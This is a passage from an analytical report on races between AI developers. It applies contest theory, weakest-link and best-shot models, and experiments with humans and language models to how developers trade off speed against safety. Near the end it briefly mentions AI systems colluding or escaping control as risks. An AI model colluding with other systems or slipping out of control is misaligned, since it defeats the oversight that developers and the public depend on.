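If the laggard would otherwise gamble on technology it understands poorly, the front-runner may make both states safer by letting it catch up, since the laggard can then compete with technology it understands better. But if losing would hurt the laggard less, or its technology is too weak to win with, it waits, and it may become dangerous only after catching up, when it has something worth deploying. A pause by the front-runner could therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on what the laggard would have done without the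 pause.

Shared safety research can also make the second mover bolder. In one of the draft's examples with fairly low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version available to it if each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage of the race. A method that cut this risk from 21% to 16% would make each use safer but raise the overall chance of disaster. If the first mover publishes such a method, its rival may take more risks because the technology seems safe enough to use. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and note that larger improvements do reduce the overall danger.

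### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival's risk-taking. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant.

This is the race described earlier, in which Unsafe development is faster than Safe. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2. If one player chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. The winner's prize of 100 units was worth £2, and tied players shared it. Races lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last.

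A winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

In each round, both players chose at the same time after seeing all earlier play, and neither committed to anything beyond that round. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a rival's past behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of how a second mover would respond to a committed safety budget. It also cannot show whether matching outweighs free-riding, because the rules make free-riding impossible.

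As in the theoretical models, the rules rewarded players for being slightly less careful than a rival who was certain to be cautious, though a rival who might retaliate gave them a reason to hold back. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who matched an always-Safe rival would tie and collect 59 units. A player who chose Unsafe just once would win outright and could expect 99 units, even after allowing for the risk of a setback.

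Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both treatments. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, and it did not. In the 10% treatment, which they added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two, though the difference was modest (about a third of a standard deviation).

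The evidence for matching comes from exploratory analyses. In a model without interactions between the predictors, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A player who would choose Unsafe 50% of the time after the rival chose Safe would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after the rival chose Unsafe. In a model where the response to the rival could vary with the player's own last choice and position, the odds were still about 1.8 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position.

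The pre-registered analysis gives weaker support, with estimated odds about 1.3 times as high, just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.057). Unlike the exploratory models, it gives each pair its own baseline, so a pair that was reckless throughout is not counted as two players reacting to each other. These baselines may also remove some real matching, since players who copy each other can make their whole race more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that neither kind of analysis isolates the effect of one player's choice on the other's next move.

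The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). But among players whose own last choice was Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

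The odds of choosing Unsafe later were also about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high for players who began with an Unsafe choice. This may reflect lasting differences between people rather than a response to the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population whose members imitate successful strategies. When members strongly favour imitating higher earners, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the most successful strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start Safe and then copy. Matching therefore suits the riskier races, but it can sustain recklessness as easily as caution.

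The participants could win a few pounds, and 44% of the analysed sample were South African nationals. Their choices are a poor guide to how much an AI company would match a rival, though they are evidence that people react to a competitor's conduct even when the competitor's caution does not protect them. Experiments on sequential contests test this kind of reciprocity more directly.

### Language models in the same race

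*Humans Are More Diverse* reports how seven language models played the same race in groups of two to five. In the two-player races, Fernández Domingos and Han's human participants varied more in how they played than the models, which tended towards more extreme policies. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could still respond differently to their rivals' choices and to being ahead or behind, so a model's overall rate of Unsafe choices does not show whether it was matching its rivals.

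The researchers also tested whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but struggled to track the race or work out expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the answer labels could alter their later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. A model that seems to match its rival may therefore be reacting to the wording of the task, or may have lost track of who is ahead.

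In the races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. The results therefore don't help decide between Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a crowded race is more dangerous and Polborn's prediction that it is safer.

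## What sequential contest theory predicts

A second mover might also spend what it would have spent without seeing its rival's choice. The best theoretical support for this comes from models of contests for a prize. In the simplest contest, two equal rivals spend the same amounts whether they choose simultaneously or in turn. The order affects spending when one rival has more at stake or when a third joins.

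Economists developed much of contest theory to study rent seeking, in which firms spend money lobbying for a government favour such as a monopoly. When the theory is applied to AI, the first mover commits to spending on speed rather than safety. Safety enters only indirectly, if developers pay for speed with money they would otherwise spend on safety.

### The second mover's reply

In a lottery contest, spending works like buying raffle tickets. If the first mover spends x₁ and the second spends x₂, the second wins with probability x₂/(x₁ + x₂). Neither gets its money back, whoever wins. If the prize is worth V to the second mover, its expected payoff is

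V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂) − x₂.

One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by about x₁/(x₁ + x₂)². The unit costs 1, so the second mover keeps spending until V times this increase has fallen to 1. At that point (x₁ + x₂)² = V·x₁, which gives the reply that Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, use as the basis of their analysis:

x₂ = √(V·x₁) − x₁.

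If x₁ is V or more, the second mover spends nothing. The table shows the second mover's replies and each player's expected payoff when the prize is worth 100 to each.

| First mover spends | Second mover replies | First mover's chance of winning | First mover's payoff | Second mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 16 | 24 | 40% | 24 | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 24 | 60% | 24 | 16 |
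| 64 | 16 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If the prize is worth 100 and the rival spends 1, the second mover does best to spend 9, which wins nine times out of ten. Spending more would barely raise its chances. As the rival spends more, extra spending does more to improve the second mover's chances, so it spends more too, until both spend 25, a quarter of the prize. Past that point, extra spending helps the second mover less, and it starts to cut back. Speed spending is therefore a strategic complement for the second mover when the rival's spending, x₁, is below a quarter of the prize (V/4) and a strategic substitute when it is above.

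### Two equal rivals

The first mover can predict the second mover's reply to any amount it spends. If it spends x₁, total spending will be √(V·x₁), so its chance of winning is √(x₁/V) and its payoff is √(V·x₁) − x₁. This is the same formula as the second mover's reply, and both are highest at x₁ = V/4. Each player therefore spends V/4 and expects a payoff of V/4, as when they choose simultaneously. Economists credit this neutrality result to Linster's *Stackelberg Rent-Seeking* (1993).

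The second mover would still change its spending if the first mover spent 64. But its reply curve is flat at its peak, which is where equal rivals end up when they choose simultaneously. A first mover that spends slightly more or less than 25 barely changes its rival's reply, so it gains nothing from going first.

The prediction that the first mover spends V/4 is fragile because it assumes that the first mover wants neither a calmer race nor a weaker competitor. Even a mild wish for either might easily change its spending, since the effect on its own payoff is small. Cutting its spending from 25 to 16 lowers its payoff by only 1 and raises its rival's by 11. Increasing it to 36 also lowers its own payoff by 1, and lowers its rival's by 9.

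### When one developer has more at stake

Suppose winning is worth 100 to developer A and 80 to developer B. If they choose their spending simultaneously, each one's spending must be the best reply to the other's, so total spending equals both √(100·x_B) and √(80·x_A). B therefore spends 80% as much as A, with A spending 24.7 and B spending 19.8.

If two contestants move in turn, the first mover's expected payoff is v₁·√(x₁/v₂) − x₁, where x₁ is its spending and v₁ and v₂ are the prize's worth to the first and second movers. It does best by spending v₁²/(4v₂), provided this isn't enough to make the second mover drop out.

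| Order | A spends | B spends | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 24.7 | 19.8 | 44.4 | 30.9 | 15.8 |
| A first | 31.25 | 18.75 | 50 | 31.25 | 11.25 |
| B first | 24 | 16 | 40 | 36 | 16 |

B's reply curve peaks when A spends 20. A already spends more than that under simultaneous choice, so any further increase makes B spend less. When A moves first, it therefore spends even more, but it gains only about 0.4, while B loses about 4.6.

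A's best response is highest when B spends 25. B spends less than that, so if B cuts its spending further, A will cut its spending too. When B moves first, it spends 3.8 less, and A responds by spending only 0.7 less. This lowers B's chance of winning from 44% to 40%, which B accepts because the savings are worth slightly more than the lost chance.

*Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) found the same pattern in a broader class of contests. The favourite, meaning the player with a better than even chance of winning, commits to spending more when it moves first than it would if both players chose simultaneously, while an underdog that moves first commits to spending less.

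A front-runner in capability can be the favourite even if both developers value winning equally. Suppose the prize is worth 80 to each, but every unit the front-runner spends counts as much as 1.25 units from the laggard. The front-runner's spending, multiplied by 1.25, then equals A's in each row of the table, and the laggard's spending equals B's. The race in this example becomes more intense if the front-runner commits first and calmer if the laggard does.

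### Driving a rival out

When the first mover's stake, v₁, is at least twice the second mover's, v₂, the first mover spends enough to make its rival give up. It spends exactly v₂, because at that level even the second mover's first unit of spending would buy a chance of winning worth no more than it costs, and spending more would gain the first mover nothing.

For example, if B's prize is worth 40 instead of 80, A spends 40 when it moves first, B spends nothing, and A wins for certain with a payoff of 60. If they chose simultaneously, A would spend 20.4, B would spend 8.2, and A's expected payoff would be 51. A first mover with much more at stake than its rival therefore has a reason to nearly double its speed spending to remove that rival from the contest.

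Yet A would do even better if B went first. B would then spend only 4, A would respond with 16, and A's expected payoff would be 64. A would have a one-in-five chance of losing, but it would spend 24 less than it needs to drive B out. A developer with less at stake can never use deterrence itself, because deterrence requires the first mover to have the larger prize.

### Which order developers would choose

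Since A prefers to follow and B prefers to lead, they don't need anyone to impose an order. Baik and Shogren (1992) and Leininger (1993) showed this independently by adding a stage before the contest, as Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010) recount in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*. In that stage, each player commits to spending early or late. If both choose the same time, they spend simultaneously.

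With prizes of 100 for A and 80 for B, B goes early whatever A does. If A also goes early, B gets 15.8 instead of the 11.25 it would get by following. If A goes late, B gets 16 by leading instead of 15.8. A therefore waits, and gets 36 instead of 30.9. B gains only 0.2 from leading compared with simultaneous choice, so its stronger reason to go early is to stop A from leading.

So the underdog moves first, both players are better off than in any other order, and less money goes into the race. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests*, a comment on Leininger's article, points out that this contradicts the usual presumption that rivals compete for the first move. They do compete for it in Varian's model of a shared good, where each player wants to move first so that it can commit to paying nothing. Whether to expect AI developers to hurry or wait therefore depends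 partly on which model is closer to AI development.

Two players with equal prizes have no reason to care about the order in which they move. But in *Sequential Contests*, Morgan (2003) finds that players who are identical at the outset both prefer to move in turn if they must settle the order before they know how much winning will be worth to each of them.

The table above can illustrate why. Suppose one player values the prize at 100 and the other at 80, the first mover is equally likely to be either one, and both learn which before they spend. Each player's expected net payoff is then 23.6, whether it leads or follows, compared with 23.3 if they spend simultaneously. Both gain even though they spend slightly more in total (45 on average instead of 44.4), because the prize goes more often to the player that values it more. Ludwig (2011), in *Contests*, likewise finds that someone who wants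 contestants to spend as much as possible would have them move in turn, and that the contestants also benefit from this if one tends to value the prize highly when the other does not.

### Three or more rivals

Among equal players, the order of moves matters only when there are at least three, as Nelson and Ryvkin (2024) explain in *Contests with sequential moves* before testing the prediction on students. With three or more players, x₁ in the formula becomes the combined spending of all the others. When three equal players choose simultaneously, each player's rivals together spend about 44% of the prize, well past the 25% at which the reply curve peaks. So if one player could commit to spending more before the others chose, the others would spend less.

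Dixit had already found that, with many players, any one of them will overcommit if there is no odds-on favourite among its rivals. This condition holds easily in a crowded race between similar companies. A first mover then makes the race more intense even if it has no more at stake than anyone else.

Hinnosaar (2024), in *Optimal sequential contests*, extended this to any number of equal players moving in any number of stages, with the spending so far made public after each stage. His two main predictions for contests with at least three players are that earlier movers spend and earn more than later ones, and that total spending rises when more stages let players see more of what others have spent.

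Earlier movers spend more because more players will see their spending and be discouraged by it. They also earn more, because each unit spent brings every player the same expected return. In a long line of players moving one at a time, the first spends about half the value of the prize and the second about a quarter.

Total spending rises even though early spending discourages later spending, because the followers always cut back by less than the first mover adds. If they cut back by as much or more, the first mover could improve its chance of winning without raising total spending, so it would keep adding until they cut back by less.

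Applied to four developers, Hinnosaar's method gives these totals:

| Order | Total spending, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
| All four at once | 75% |
| One, then three | 83% |
| Two, then two | 85% |
| One at a time | 91% |

Moving one at a time leaves the four with a combined profit of 9% of the prize, instead of 25%. Two pairs spend more than one first mover with three followers because there are four cases of one developer seeing another's budget instead of three. Three first movers and one follower would spend the same total as one first mover and three followers. (With three developers, the total goes from 75% for one first mover and two followers to about 79% for one at a time, according to *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019).)

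Information about rivals' effort can matter more than the number of competitors. In Hinnosaar's model, five players who move in turn exert more total effort than 24 who move at once. He concludes that organisers should publish each player's effort when effort is useful, as in most research, and hide it when effort is wasteful, as in lobbying. If racing for more capable AI makes everyone less safe, the model gives a reason to be wary of rules that make developers announce their computing budgets as they commit them, although disclosure may have other benefits.

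Glazer and Hassin, in *Sequential rent seeking* (2000), concluded that earlier movers need not make larger profits than later ones, though they agreed that the players together earn less than if they had all moved at once. Hinnosaar's proof of an early-mover advantage applies to equal players who each move once.

The same mathematics supports Varian's warning about first movers. In an earlier version of the paper, Hinnosaar (2018) applies it to players who divide their resources between private use and a shared good that makes private use more valuable. Players who move early and in public free-ride on later players by committing to high private spending, which leaves little for the shared good. The shared good is therefore largest when everyone chooses at once.

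### Unknown prizes and reversible spending

These predictions assume that the first mover knows what winning is worth to its rival. If the first mover doesn't know, it has to choose the same budget for all the rivals it might face. The second mover's reply stays the same, because it depends only on the second mover's own prize and the first mover's budget.

In an example from Brookins and colleagues, the leader knows only that its rival's prize is equally likely to be worth anything from 100 to 900. If the leader's own prize is worth 900, it spends about 252 under their formula. That drives out the rival only if the rival's prize is worth 252 or less, and the chance of that is 19%. If the leader had known that the rival's prize was worth 500, it would have spent 405. AI developers disagree publicly about how valuable and how near advanced systems are, so a leader can hardly be sure how much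 it would take to make a laggard give up.

The advantage of going early can reverse. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with sequential entry and incomplete information*, studied contests in which the highest spender is certain to win and players do not know one another's stakes. In these contests, a later mover always expects to do better than an earlier one, because it can see the bids so far and either beat them narrowly or save its money. In a lottery contest, by contrast, a player who outspends a rival still has a good chance of losing.

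Spending must also be final for these predictions to hold. When B moves first in the unequal contest, it spends 16 and A replies with 24. But B's best reply to 24 is 19.8, so B would add 3.8 if it could. If A expects this, it has no reason to hold back, and the two end up spending what they would have spent simultaneously. A's commitment to 31.25 is more credible. After B replies with 18.75, A would prefer to spend less, but it can't recover money it has already spent on training a model.

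The order that both developers prefer thus depends on a promise not to spend more on speed later, which is hard to make believable, whereas the order that makes the race more intense requires only early spending. Hinnosaar sees no reason why letting equal players add more at the end would change the outcome. He also cites Leininger and Yang (1994), who found that players who can keep reacting to each other indefinitely may collude. In a race between AI developers, this could mean that both slow down.

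### When spending damages the prize

In all of these contests, the prize is fixed no matter how hard the players compete, and there is no disaster that could hurt them all. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi dropped the first assumption by letting each player's spending reduce what the winner receives. They found that the neutrality result then typically fails, even for two equal players.

In one of their models, two players each have 10 units, which they divide between competing for a prize and producing it. If they put x₁ and x₂ into competing, the prize is worth √((10 − x₁)(10 − x₂)), and each player's chance of winning is its share of the total put into competing. When they choose simultaneously, each puts 5 into competing and has an expected payoff of 2.5.

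If one moves first, it does best by putting in only about 3.9. The second mover holds back too, but less, and puts in about 4.8. Both are better off, with expected payoffs of about 2.56 for the first mover and 3.09 for the second, and each would be willing to lead if the other would not. The first mover gains despite a lower chance of winning because the prize is now worth more.

This depends on how the two players' damage to the prize combines. In the example, the more one player's spending has already reduced the prize, the less the other's spending reduces it further. If one player's spending instead made the other's more destructive, speed spending would be a strategic substitute for both players. A first mover would then commit to competing harder, so neither player would want to follow and both would move early.

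## How separate safety efforts combine into one risk

Contest theory predicts how hard developers compete, but the danger also depends on how their separate safety levels combine. This is the first point on which the arguments for free-riding and for matching diverge. A second mover can rely on a rival's caution if one careful developer is enough to keep everyone safe, but not if the least careful developer can cause a disaster alone.

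### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals provide. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compared this with two other cases. In the weakest-link case, each person is responsible for something like one link of a chain. In the best-shot case, a community needs only one success, which anyone's effort might achieve. He found that, compared with when contributions add up, people fall short of the ideal amount by less in the weakest-link case and by more in the best-shot case. He thought this could explain why people are so unselfish in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their duty.

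Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same three cases to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work, using a city's defences as an illustration. If the strength of a wall depends on the builders' combined effort, it is a total-effort problem. If the wall is only as good as its lowest point, it is a weakest-link problem. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot problem.

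The earlier shared-good example, in which developer A values safety at 20 and developer B at 10, shows how this changes the effect of move order. The first mover again commits to a safety budget.

| How safety combines | Simultaneous choice | A moves first | B moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A 20, B 0 | A 0, B 10 | A 20, B 0 |
| Weakest link | Any equal level up to 10 | 10 each | 10 each |
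| Best shot | A 20, B 0, or A 0, B 10 | A 0, B 10 | A 20, B 0 |

Under the weakest-link rule, the second mover matches the first up to the level it wants for itself. A gains nothing by going above 10, because B won't follow. Whichever developer moves first has no reason to start lower, because it knows the second will match it. Moving in turn therefore removes the risk that both stay low because each expects the other to, and it doesn't matter who goes first. Varian proved this for any two players with different values and costs.

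He treated best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the keener player providing all the effort when both choose at once. The table shows that the two differ when the players move in sequence. Under total effort, A would be tempted to add to B's 10 units later. Under best shot, A's first 10 units would add nothing to joint safety. A would have to provide the full 20 units to raise joint safety from 10 to 20, which would lower its payoff from 46.1 to 39.9. A therefore has no reason to step in later, and B knows this. A first mover that wants to free-ride needs a binding commitment not to add effort later under total effort, but under best shot it only needs to move first.

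Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this ranking in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people contribute in sequence under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free-riding is lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. When people contributed simultaneously, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

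### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

None of these players loses a race by being careful. The following model, invented for this report as an illustration, adds a race. Its numbers are not estimates of real risks.

Two developers each have a budget of 1. Developer i puts xᵢ into speed and the remaining 1 − xᵢ into safety, and wins with probability xᵢ/(x₁ + x₂), as in a lottery contest. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster and 0 if there is one. The loser gets 0 either way. The first mover commits to its split, and the second mover sees that split before choosing its own.

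Suppose first that the chance of avoiding disaster is the average of the two safety levels, or 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2. This is total effort on a scale from 0 to 1. The second mover's expected payoff is

[1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2] · x₂/(x₁ + x₂) = x₂/(x₁ + x₂) − x₂/2.

This is half the payoff from a lottery contest with a prize of 2. A unit of speed costs the developer no extra money, but it takes half a unit from joint safety, and that loss works like a price. The reply curve from the previous section therefore applies with V = 2:

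x₂ = √(2x₁) − x₁.

If only the winner's own safety matters, the second mover's payoff is x₂(1 − x₂)/(x₁ + x₂), and its best reply is to choose speed √(x₁² + x₁) − x₁. Under weakest link, it uses this reply if that makes it the less careful of the two. Otherwise it copies the first mover, because being more careful would slow it down without making anyone safer. Under best shot, the second mover puts everything into speed if the first mover's safety is above about 0.38. Below that level, it provides the safety itself. The table gives the second mover's safety in each case.

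| First mover's safety | Average safety | Winner's own safety | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |

With average safety, the second mover spends less on safety as the first mover's safety rises to 0.5, then more as it rises further. As in the plain contest, extra speed raises the second mover's chance of winning most when the two are level, which happens when the first mover's safety is 0.5. The decline below 0.5 is only partly free-riding, because the first mover's caution both protects the second mover and makes extra speed more useful to it.

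When only the winner's own safety counts, the second mover always responds to more safety from the first mover by adding some of its own, but much less. Under weakest link, it matches the first mover exactly until the first mover's safety reaches two thirds of its budget, and then increases its own safety more slowly. Under best shot, the second mover free-rides, as people fear a careful developer's rival will. If the first mover puts half its budget into safety, the second mover puts in nothing.

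### What the first mover does about it

A first mover that foresees these replies chooses as follows. "Chance" is the chance of avoiding disaster when the developers move in turn.

| How safety combines | Safety if simultaneous | First mover's safety | Second mover's safety | Chance | First mover's payoff | Second mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
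| Winner's own safety | 0.667 each | 0.719 | 0.681 | 0.699 | 0.337 | 0.362 |
| Weakest link | Any equal level up to 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Best shot | One 0, the other 0.586 | 0 | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.172 |

In all four cases, the developers would do best by putting almost nothing into speed. Each would then win half the time with hardly any risk, for a payoff of nearly 0.5.

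With average safety the order makes no difference, which is the neutrality result for equal rivals expressed in units of safety.

When the winner's safety level determines the risk, the first mover is more careful than it would be if both developers chose at once. Its caution makes the second mover slow down a little too, so the first mover's chance of winning falls only from 50% to 47%, and its system is safer if it wins. The second mover gains more than the first. This is the only one of the four cases in which the first mover would want to change its choice afterwards. Once the second mover had settled on a safety level of 0.681, the first would prefer to cut its own from 0.719 to about 0.67.

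In the weakest-link case, simultaneous choice allows a range of outcomes. In each, both developers choose the same level of safety, as in Polborn's model, and in the worst they choose none. If one developer moves first, it picks the safest of these outcomes. Even that outcome leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster, whereas two developers who weren't competing would choose full safety. Polborn likewise argues that competition takes away much of the benefit in Hirshleifer's hopeful result for weakest-link goods.

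Under best shot, the first mover puts its whole budget into speed. The second mover then has to provide all the safety, and wins only 29% of the time. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to commit first, because the first mover's payoff is more than twice the second's.

These four cases leave out the possibility that either developer's system could cause a disaster independently of the other's. The chance of avoiding disaster is then the product of the two safety levels. The first mover's safety multiplies all the second mover's possible payoffs by the same number, and this scaling does not change how the second mover should divide its budget. The second mover therefore responds as it does when only the winner's own safety counts, and matches throughout. If the developers choose at the same time, each has a safety level of 0.667 and they avoid disaster with probability 0.444. If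 they move in turn, the first mover chooses 0.777 and the second 0.701, which raises the probability to 0.545.

In the model, adding a third developer increases the risk of disaster. When the risk depends on the developers' average safety and all choose at once, safety falls from 0.5 with two developers to 0.333 with three. If one of the three commits first, it puts its whole budget into speed. The other two respond with a safety level of about 0.41 each, but the chance of avoiding disaster still drops further, to 0.27. When only the winner's own safety matters and all choose at once, three developers each choose a safety level of 0.6, compared with 0.667 for two.

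In two recent models, both with simultaneous choices, more competitors also mean more speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each added company gives every company more rivals to take the prize from and a smaller share of the total danger to worry about. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Polborn's earlier model predicts the opposite, but in that model a catastrophe is much worse than losing the race, while in the model above the two are equally bad.

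### When the loser has something left to lose

A developer that would be ruined by losing has no reason to care whether the winner's system is safe. Suppose a loser that survives now receives w, while the winner still receives 1 and a disaster still gives everyone 0. The value of w is higher if the loser keeps a good business or shares in the benefits of its rival's success, or if the developer regards a disaster as much worse than losing. On this scale, w is 0.91 in Polborn's example.

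When overall safety is the average of the two developers' safety, a developer with stake w spends √(2(1 − w)y) − y on speed if its rival spends y. The stake reduces the prize it is competing for from 2 to 2(1 − w). If both developers have a stake of 0.3, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the order of moves still doesn't matter.

The order in which the developers move matters a great deal if their stakes differ. The table gives the results when one developer, called cautious, has a w of 0.3 and the other, called reckless, has a w of 0.

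| Order | Cautious developer's safety | Reckless developer's safety | Chance of avoiding disaster | Cautious developer's payoff | Reckless developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.661 | 0.516 | 0.588 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| Cautious first | 0.837 | 0.592 | 0.714 | 0.357 | 0.510 |
| Reckless first | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.357 |

When the cautious developer commits first, it spends more on safety than it would if both chose simultaneously, and the reckless developer partly matches it. When the reckless developer commits first, it cuts its safety spending almost by half, and the cautious one makes up a little of the difference. The reckless developer is then free-riding, as the first mover does in Varian's model of a shared good. In Varian's model, however, the harmful order is the one in which the party that cares more about the good moves first. The order is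 reversed here because the developers are also competing for a prize. The cautious developer could still leave safety to its rival by committing to high speed, but because its prize is smaller, it does better by making the race less intense.

Both developers would also choose the safer order. The cautious developer does better by committing early whatever its rival does, and given that, the reckless developer does better by waiting. If w is at least 0.5, a cautious first mover facing this reckless rival would give up the race and put its whole budget into safety. The second mover would then need hardly any speed to win.

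When the cautious developer leads, it may not stay cautious. After the reckless developer has replied, the cautious one would like to raise its speed spending from 0.163 to 0.348. If the reckless developer expects this, the outcome moves back towards the simultaneous one. When the reckless developer leads, it would later prefer to cut its speed spending from 0.714 to 0.47, but it cannot turn computing time already spent on training into safety work, so its commitment holds.

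Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study the loser's stake in a race between two countries that want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The countries decide at the same time whether to pause, which makes a country's system fully safe, or race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. A country that loses safely keeps 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C, which can be larger than the value of winning. If C is high enough, it is rational for both countries to pause, and the smaller W is, the lower C needs to be.

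When the harm from a catastrophe is in the model's middle range, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In what Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust, each country would pause if it knew that the other would, and both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each may race for fear of pausing alone. Moving in turn would remove that fear, because if the first country paused visibly and irrevocably, the second would pause too. In another region of the model, which they call subversion, the front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. The paper's conclusion that a ban may be in a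 country's own interest depends mainly on how harmful leaders believe a catastrophe would be.

A larger stake makes a developer more careful, but it can also make the developer less inclined to match a rival's restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a company that commits to putting less of its computing power into capability research before its rivals choose their own shares. A company that survives without winning keeps the rest of its business. When N companies are moving at nearly the same speed, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times that business. Otherwise they speed up.

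The condition arises because each rival becomes more likely to win when the first mover slows. A company with little besides the prize then has less to gain from going faster and more to lose in a catastrophe. A company with a large business to fall back on is affected more by how close the contest is. If its chance of winning rises from a third towards a half, extra speed changes its odds by more, so it speeds up. With only two companies, the threshold is zero and the rival always slows.

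In the paper's main scenario, there are three companies and the prize is worth three times the business. This is exactly the threshold, so rivals ignore a small cut in research by the first mover, but they respond to a large one. If the first mover cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three made the full cut. The 75% is an assumption taken from a forecasting group's worked example, so the proportions are more informative than the levels. They suggest that rivals partly match the cut, and that the first mover gives up most of its research for about a quarter of the safety that a shared limit would bring.

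### Which dangers fit which case

Safety research is closest to best shot when one discovery would solve a problem for everyone and other developers can adopt it cheaply. It is closer to total effort when progress comes from many small results. Developers have an incentive to free-ride in both cases, and the second mover may end up funding the research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading companies collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Under best shot, such an agreement would also settle who does the work, so no company could avoid its share by refusing first. The cost of applying a published method doesn't fit best shot, because each developer has to bear it.

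Theft of a model's weights is a weakest-link problem if several companies have equally dangerous models and the thief targets the one with the poorest security. If the thief picks a company at random, the risk depends on the companies' average security. If one company's model is far ahead of the rest, the risk depends mostly on that company's security, and precautions at the other companies do little to reduce it.

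For a disaster that starts inside a developer's own system, such as a loss of control, the way safety efforts combine depends on how many systems are dangerous and how alike they are. If the first sufficiently advanced system determines the outcome, only the winner's safety matters, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. If several such systems operate at once and fail for unrelated reasons, the risks are independent. If they all fail beyond the same unknown level of capability or freedom, the risk depends on the least restricted system, which is Polborn's weakest link. The similarity between AI products that Choi and colleagues discuss would therefore move the risk from the independent case towards the weakest-link case. In each of these cases the second mover matches the first mover's safety effort at least in part, so free-riding is mainly a concern for research and much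 less for precautions on a developer's own system.

Anthropic's six-week delay covers several kinds of safety work. Better weight security helps others most if Anthropic would have been the easiest target, and better alignment of its next model matters most if that model turns out to be the most capable. Any findings it publishes could protect everyone. A rival might sensibly match the precautions but leave the research to Anthropic.

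Some dangers fit none of the cases because they come from interactions between systems. Two AI systems that are each safe alone might collude, or fail together because they share components. No formula that adds, averages or compares the developers' separate safety levels can represent such a risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers that connect research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, found only six that discussed the idea that individually safe systems may be unsafe together.

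### What the model leaves out

The model's most important assumption is the fixed budget, which means every unit of safety comes out of speed. A developer that can raise more money may be able to increase both, but it is unclear whether more money makes AI safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. In the fixed-budget model, this can happen only if a disaster is worse than losing.

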